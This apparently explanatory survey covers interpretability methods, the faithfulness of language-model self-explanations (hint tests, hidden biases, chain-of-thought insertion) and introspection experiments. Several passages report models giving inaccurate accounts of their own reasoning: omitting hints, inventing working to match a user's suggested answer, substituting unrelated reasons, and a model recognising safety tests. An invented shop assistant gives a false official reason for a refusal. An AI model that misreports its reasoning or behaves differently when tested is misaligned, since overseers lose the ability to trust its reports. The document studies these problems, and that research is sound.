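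## Is there one correct causal account of a network?

Current tests usually cannot single out one correct causal account of a network. In networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate, many conflicting accounts get perfect scores. The claims that hold in all of those accounts are the safest for an agent to use when explaining its own behaviour.

### Many accounts of one small network

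Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests guarantee a unique explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations both by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

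| Question | Test | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | The circuit gives every right answer on its own | 85 circuits |
| What does each neuron in a circuit compute? | A logic gate for each neuron fits its activations | About 536 readings per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Interchange interventions | Both of the algorithms tried |
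| Where in the network is the algorithm? | Interchange interventions | 159 placements of the two algorithms |

The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, although 56 different formulas of the permitted size compute XOR.

Two accounts of the same network can both pass, as in this invented example. The network has two inputs, A and B, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The first layer computes p, which is 1 if at least one input is on, q, which is 1 if both are on, and a, which is a copy of A. The second layer computes r = a − q and s = p − a, and the network answers "yes" if r + s is greater than 0.5.

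| A | B | p | q | a | r | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

In one account, the network computes whether at least one input is on (p) and whether both are on (q), and outputs "yes" when p is true and q is false. In the other, it computes whether only A is on (r) and whether only B is on (s), and outputs "yes" when either is true.

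Because r + s always equals p − q, copying p or q from another run gives a "yes" only when p is 1 and q is 0, as the first account predicts. Copying r or s gives a "yes" whenever at least one of them is 1, as the second predicts. Both accounts therefore score 100% on every pair of inputs. The full arithmetic contains both sets of variables, but each account passes as a complete short description using only its own set.

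Larger networks had more causal accounts. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of accounts, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

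Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but these models show signs of the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some circuits with few parts in common must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between the circuits' outputs does not change the answer.

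Sometimes a network has several causal accounts because it uses several mechanisms. Makou and colleagues review cases in which models run more than one algorithm for the same task, or in which backup attention heads take over by a different mechanism when researchers disable the usual ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over examples can merge such mechanisms into a single circuit. In those cases, the account should be longer and include each mechanism.

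### With a free choice of map, any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search restricts the alignment map between activations and variables to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

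- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper also proves that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers before training. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice for language models.

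The earlier addition example shows why the proof works. Suppose a network adds three digits correctly, and we hypothesise that it first computes S = a + b. The experimenter uses the map to translate activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate between runs, and translates the result back.

1. For ordinary inputs, the map gives every input its own value on each coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so any coordinate can stand for S.
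2. Swapping that coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any activations it has not already used.
3. The hypothesis predicts an output of 12, so the map picks activations that make the network output 12. It never runs out, because the possible swaps can be numbered, while the activations that lead to 12 are too many to number.

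The prediction holds whether or not the network computes a + b, because the map itself contains the answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Experiments show that flexible maps can be learned. The researchers again used the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With rotations as the maps, the network fitted the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seemed to show where it kept its intermediate results. With a small reversible neural network as the map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

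The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the hypothesis had one variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps fitted this hypothesis perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task and untrained models cannot.

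However, the learned map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false fits.

### Is a linear map enough of a restriction?

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the fit of a linear map improved roughly as the model did, and was good only late in training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot turn it into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

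*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also commonly use linear maps between brains and models. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences that way. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as linear. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which some researchers call non-linear and others call a linear feature with more than one dimension.

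But linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false variable that combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output.

Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject in one coordinate and uses another to choose between "is" and "are". "The man" gives (−3, −1), "the woman" gives (3, −1), and the model writes "are" only if the second number is positive, so gender has no effect on the verb. An experimenter then replaces the man's value along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), with the woman's. The two sentences differ by (6, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (3, 3). Adding it changes the man's coordinates to (0, 2), and the model writes "are", which makes gender appear to control the verb.

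The researchers found such a variable in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. They then used the same kind of map to look for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed to find it. This time the swaps worked well. But deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them, but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion.

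A second check supports the same conclusion. The researchers moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For a real variable (whether the subject is singular or plural), the original prompts already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. The original prompts for the supposed carry lay in a neutral region, outside the regions that added or subtracted 10.

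A linear restriction therefore rules out the worst false fits, but researchers still need to check high scores in this way. The paper proves a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

### More criteria and random baselines

Another reply is to require an account to pass several independent tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons many accounts can fit, each with a different remedy. The permitted explanations may be too flexible, in which case researchers should restrict them. The network may also have several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, in which case researchers should run more kinds of intervention.

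A network might contain two separate circuits that each compute XOR. Each circuit passes a test that deletes the rest of the network. An interchange intervention on one circuit can fail to change the output because the other still produces the original answer, which reveals the redundancy.

Simplicity is a weaker criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an account that is completely different from the sparsest one.

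Agreement across examples can at least show which parts matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for individual examples in five language models. A large share of each circuit came from the same set of components, and deleting that set reduced accuracy more than deleting a random set of the same size. But the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so the result is better evidence of where the computation happens than of how the model does it.

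Random baselines address a different error, which is finding a pattern that isn't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for neural networks, in which the same analysis is run on a network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

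This check would have exposed the flexible maps that fitted untrained Pythia models. It is less useful for choosing between rival accounts of a trained network. Both accounts of the invented XOR network might fail on random networks, in which case the check would not help choose between them. Parasite features could also pass, since training may create both of the directions they combine. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar.

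### Tracking accounts without choosing one

Researchers can also accept that many accounts fit a network and ask whether two networks share the same ones. Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers compare two networks without writing down what either computes.

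Their method makes variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then asks whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. A comparison counts as 1 if the model's own variant is at least as close, and as 0 otherwise. If s is the total over n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

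1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models are interchangeable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

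On the Mary and John task, pairs of models within one family averaged 0.73, pairs within the other averaged 0.92, and pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the result holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method starts from a circuit, so errors in finding that circuit carry over to its results. It compares activations only through linear transformations, and it doesn't determine which of the shared accounts to give a person who asks why the model did something.

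### Judging accounts by their usefulness

Researchers who take a pragmatic approach to interpretability judge a method by what it helps people do, without settling whether a network has one correct causal account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how an interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved to this approach. The team picks a long-term goal, finds a measurable proxy task for it on current models, and checks whether a method improves results on that task.

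Nanda's main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the safety tests became informative again without the researchers needing a complete account of how the model recognises tests.

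Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. In this example, subtracting the difference might suppress the model's recognition of tests or make the model generally less cautious. Either could increase misaligned behaviour in the tests, but only the first would make the tests a better guide to ordinary use. A method's usefulness is good evidence for the conditions in which someone has measured it, but rival explanations have to be considered again when the method is used in new conditions.

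### Stating exactly what a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what quantity they claim to know, which interventions they allow, and which accounts they cannot distinguish with their evidence. The earlier example of a model that refuses some prompts shows what stating these adds.

A researcher who has only observed that a layer's activations predict refusal can't conclude that setting those activations would change the refusal rate. An earlier layer might represent another concept that affects both, in which case changing the activations would have no effect on refusal.

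Now suppose the researcher adds a direction v to the activations, multiplied by a strength α, and the model refuses more often as α increases. A careful researcher would report that adding v raises the refusal rate on these prompts, and would note that v might stand for harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. The result does not establish that the model has a variable for refusal, because v may mix concepts in this way and other directions may work as well.

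More evidence can narrow the possibilities. The researcher could test whether v works on new kinds of prompt, leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and combines with other interventions as a separate variable should.

How finely to break a network down depends on the purpose. Finding a group of dimensions that together carry a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. Zaghw and colleagues note that a high-level model can agree exactly with a network under intervention without showing where in the network each of its variables is. Locating those variables requires a further claim about which parts of the network carry which variable.

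*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar proposal, and adds that which explanation is best becomes objective once researchers choose the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error. If several explanations tie for best, researchers should report them all. Asking fewer questions cannot break a tie between perfect explanations, because explanations that answer every question correctly also answer any subset correctly.

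A network may still follow one particular algorithm, but anyone who believes it does needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

### What "the" true explanation could mean

Among descriptions shorter than the network's full arithmetic, "the true explanation" could mean the best one of a stated kind for answering a stated set of questions. If several are equally good, it could more cautiously mean only what they all agree on.

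Under both accounts of the invented XOR network with only A on, switching A off or B on would have changed the answer to "no". The accounts differ on which intermediate result the answer depended on. The explanation "I said yes because A was on and B was off" therefore holds under either account, but whether "I said yes because I checked whether both were on" is true depends on which account is used.

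The same reasoning applies to the shop assistant that refused a refund because a customer threatened to dispute the payment. Suppose two accounts fit its behaviour equally well: it detects hostility and refuses hostile customers, or it estimates the chance of a payment dispute and refuses when that chance is high. Under both, it would grant the refund if the threat were deleted, so "I refused because you threatened to dispute the payment" is accurate either way, but "I refused because you were hostile" is accurate only under the first. The official reason, that the order was too old, is false under both.

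The engineer could separate the two accounts with a new test, such as a case where a friendly customer mentions that their bank has already opened a dispute. The result would justify a more detailed self-explanation. Until then, the assistant can truthfully say what made the difference without explaining how it did so.

Some claims about what made a difference are more complicated. If either an old order or a threat is enough to make the assistant refuse, and a customer presents both, the assistant still refuses when only one is removed, so an accurate explanation has to mention both.

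Reports about internal states are harder to check. For example, the activations relevant to the report "I represented this request as harmful" may fit "harmful" and "likely to be refused" equally well. An experimenter can still change those activations and see whether the report changes. If it does, the report depends on them, even if it is still unclear how best to describe what they represent.

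## Do language models' explanations name the real causes of their answers?

Language models' explanations often name real causes of their answers, but they also regularly leave out a factor that decided the answer. How often they leave one out depends on the model, the kind of factor, and whether the reader sees the model's full reasoning or only its reply.

Most models get no special training in explaining themselves. Some of their explanations come after the answer, in response to a question such as "How did you get that?" Others appear in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and some companies keep these private.

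### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph and found two paths that run in parallel:

- The approximate path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92.
- The exact path uses only the last digits. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5.

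The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but it isn't the method in the graph. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. The graph captures only part of the computation, so it can't completely rule out a carry.

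The same model's written working can be accurate for one problem and false for another. In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root, and the graph showed that it was. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. In the square-root problem, the working stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

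Tracing can therefore expose a false explanation, but it takes a few hours of human work even for a short prompt. Testing thousands of explanations requires a method that takes less human effort.

### The hint test

The hint test plants a cause in the prompt, so researchers know one thing that a complete explanation should mention. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
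2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations acknowledge the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked which ancient culture built temple mounds and lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the prompt included a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B, the model switched to B, the Hohokam. In one chain of thought, it stated that Mississippian seemed the best fit but deferred to the professor. In another, it claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and did not mention the professor.

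In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that earlier models, such as GPT-3.5, wrote reasoning that left out such hints. Chua and Evans compared three early reasoning models with ordinary ones. They counted a hint as acknowledged only if the model described the hint's effect, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the model acknowledged the hint.

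| Hint | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the hinted answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for the hinted answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models usually did much better, but they still omitted most hints other than the professor's opinion. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", every model's score was close to zero.

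Some of the omissions may not be errors, because a few of the switches that the test counted were probably accidental. Models switched answers 1–5% of the time even without a hint, due to randomness or small changes in wording, while the hints caused switches about 10–30% of the time.

### Results for newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

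DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1 (74.8%), and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the older QwQ-32B (56.3%). Size mattered little, since OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% with the same number of parameters as QwQ-32B. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Chua and Evans, partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

The scores also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young rescored the same cases with a second method, which accepted any chain of thought that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three other AI judges.

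| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, according to the second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag that looks like an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

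The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A model can easily mention a professor without indicating that the opinion changed its answer, which would satisfy the key-phrase method but not the stricter judge.

People who read only the final reply learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its replies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in a similar way. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the replies may just have been too short to mention the hint. The prompts asked for exactly one multiple-choice answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, whether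 or not it involves a hint.

The hint test can show that an explanation omitted a known cause, but not whether the rest of the explanation is accurate. It also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores misleading hints produces few cases to examine.

### Causes that nobody planted

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes that language models left out when explaining ordinary decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. An AI system read a sample of applications and proposed factors that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised a factor and one that removed or reduced it. The method flagged a factor if it changed the tested model's decisions in a consistent direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

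Adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts.

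In the hiring task, several models favoured women by about three to five percentage points and usually did not cite gender. These effects are small, and about a third of all flagged effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The method does not require anyone to suspect a particular cause in advance, but it will miss any factor that the AI system fails to propose.

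### Does an explanation help someone predict the next answer?

Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone can use an explanation to predict a model's answers to altered questions. If the explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's age determined it, a reader should expect the model to give a different diagnosis for some patients of other ages.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which compared five predictor models' guesses with and without explanations, measured this for 18 models on seven datasets, including medical records, employee profiles and moral dilemmas. Each altered question was usually another real record that differed from the original in one or two details, and the predictors always saw the original question and answer. The score is called normalized simulatability gain:

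NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they misled the predictors. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so its NSG is 0.0955 ÷ 0.275, or about 35%. The table's last column gives the percentage of cases in which the explanation led all the predictors to a wrong answer.

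| Model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG (%) | Misled every predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
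| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, being larger made little difference. Scores also varied widely by subject. The mean NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Gender determined the choice, but the explanation didn't mention it.

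Some of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often expected a small alteration to change the answer, and the explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five. The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation would have the same effect by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations worked better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families, so models with no access to the original model's reasoning provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

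### Human readers gain more confidence than accuracy

People may benefit less from these explanations than AI predictors do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

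The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question. But one explanation, which compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, led a participant to switch from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The participant inferred from this comparison that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

In the same study, AI judges gained far more than people did. Averaged over the conditions, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often. The AI judges matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers. The human study was small and used explanations from an old model, so people might gain more from newer models' explanations.

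### How a helpful explanation can omit the decisive cause

The prediction results and the hint results are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's usual rule and omit the exception that decided a particular case.

Suppose a shop's assistant follows the 30-day refund rule but refuses anyone who threatens to dispute the payment. It explains every refusal by citing the rule. A reader then predicts its decisions on 100 altered requests, ten of which combine a recent order with a threat. The reader gets 70 right without the explanation and 90 with it, because applying the 30-day rule fails only on those ten. The NSG is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 67%, even though the explanation omits the only reason for ten refusals.

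The loan decisions may be similar. If debts and credit history determine most of them, an explanation that cites only finances will usually predict the decision correctly, but it will be incomplete whenever religion changes the outcome.

A false explanation of how a model reached its answer can also pass a prediction test. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums, as long as it kept adding correctly. The test could reveal the difference only on sums where one method would produce an error that the other would not.

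### Do the explanations depend on the causes they describe?

The basic hint test gives little evidence that explanations are grounded. A model that mentioned every professor in its prompts would score well whether or not the professors influenced it, so researchers also need to check cases where the hint had no effect. Chua and Evans partly address this with a second score that penalises false claims of influence. The reasoning models did better on that score too.

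The same training shaped both a model's answers and its explanations, so the small advantage of its own explanations in the prediction test is only weak evidence that they are based on how it reached those answers. A model that learned to give weight to blood pressure may also have learned to write that blood pressure matters, without using any information about how it reached a particular diagnosis.

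Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, intervened more directly by inserting text into a model's chain of thought. They asked the model for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted an instruction to avoid that item, with either a hostile reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name), and asked the model why the item was missing.

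| Model | Still listed the item: hostile / plausible reason (%) | Disclosed the reason: hostile / plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 / 43.6 | 5.1 / 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 / 7.1 | 17.9 / 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 / 13.9 | 1.0 / 14.2 |

Without the inserted text, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the written reasoning affected the answers. But the later explanations often replaced the inserted reason with an unrelated one, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields.

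Factors other than concealment probably contributed to the low disclosure rates. The researchers asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses, including those that still listed the item, which probably lowered the rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Some chat systems also delete earlier reasoning before the next question, so the model could not consult it. However, at least one response described the hostile instruction in its private reasoning, so that model must have had access to it.

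The higher rates for plausible reasons are not strong evidence of grounding, because a model might produce a plausible reason without using its earlier reasoning. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same shortened list without ever inserting a reason, and counting how often it gives the same explanation.

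## Can language models observe their own internal states?

Language models can sometimes detect that an experimenter has altered their activations, and sometimes identify where the change was or which concept it represented. They do this unreliably, and experiments so far have not shown that a model can observe which of its states caused an answer.

A model with no access to its own states could explain its answers only by guessing at plausible causes, as an outside observer would. Such guesses can be good. In the prediction tests described earlier, explanations from unrelated models helped nearly as much as a model's own. But they are likely to miss an unusual cause, such as the threat that made the shop assistant refuse a refund.

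### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own replies. One kind of question asks for the second character of the reply it would give to a prompt. If it would continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", the right answer is "i". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

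The researchers then trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On datasets that neither model had trained on, Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though that training contained no questions about the model.

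Before the special training, models predicted their own behaviour no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%, and models still failed on long outputs such as stories.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out its reply internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. That would be privileged access, but an assistant that simulated its own refusal could only predict that it would refuse, not explain why. To find out whether a threat in the conversation caused the refusal, it would also have to simulate the conversation without the threat and compare the two results.

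Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and Llama may predict itself better only because no other model resembles it as closely. Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differ only in their random starting point. They used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, and measured two preferences:

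- The direct preference is log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2), where P is the probability the model gives the sentence.
- The stated preference is how strongly the model favours sentence 1 when a prompt asks which is better English.

If a model can introspect, the preferences it states should match those measured directly from its own probabilities better than those measured from a nearly identical model. One experiment found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's statements matched the other's probabilities, and a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no evidence of introspection.

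The two findings can both be true, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task. But a model very similar to Llama would have been a fairer comparison than GPT-4o.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar dispute about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence. Whatever the real setting, the model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well, so the first model needed no information from inside itself.

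### Concept injection

Lindsey takes a more direct approach, which is to put a known state into a model and ask about it. The procedure is called concept injection:

1. Record the activations at one layer as the model reads "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
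4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream while the model answers.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first two are accuracy and grounding, as defined earlier. The third, internality, requires that the model not infer its state from its own output. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread only by reading what it has written does not meet this criterion, because any other reader could notice the same thing.

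The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as a state before describing it. If an injection only makes the word "love" more likely, a model that has begun "I am thinking about" may write "love" without having noticed anything. Lindsey tests this criterion only indirectly, by asking the model whether there is an injected thought. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but has no obvious connection with the answer "yes".

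To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept and name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the 2025 experiments, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, and their success did not closely follow their general ability. None of the publicly released models falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often made false reports, as did models not yet trained as assistants.

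Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones dominated the reply. After an injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. After "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the vivid descriptions that accompany many successful reports.

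### Could the input explain the reports?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results have simpler explanations. They first examine experiments in which models seemed to predict facts about their own activations.

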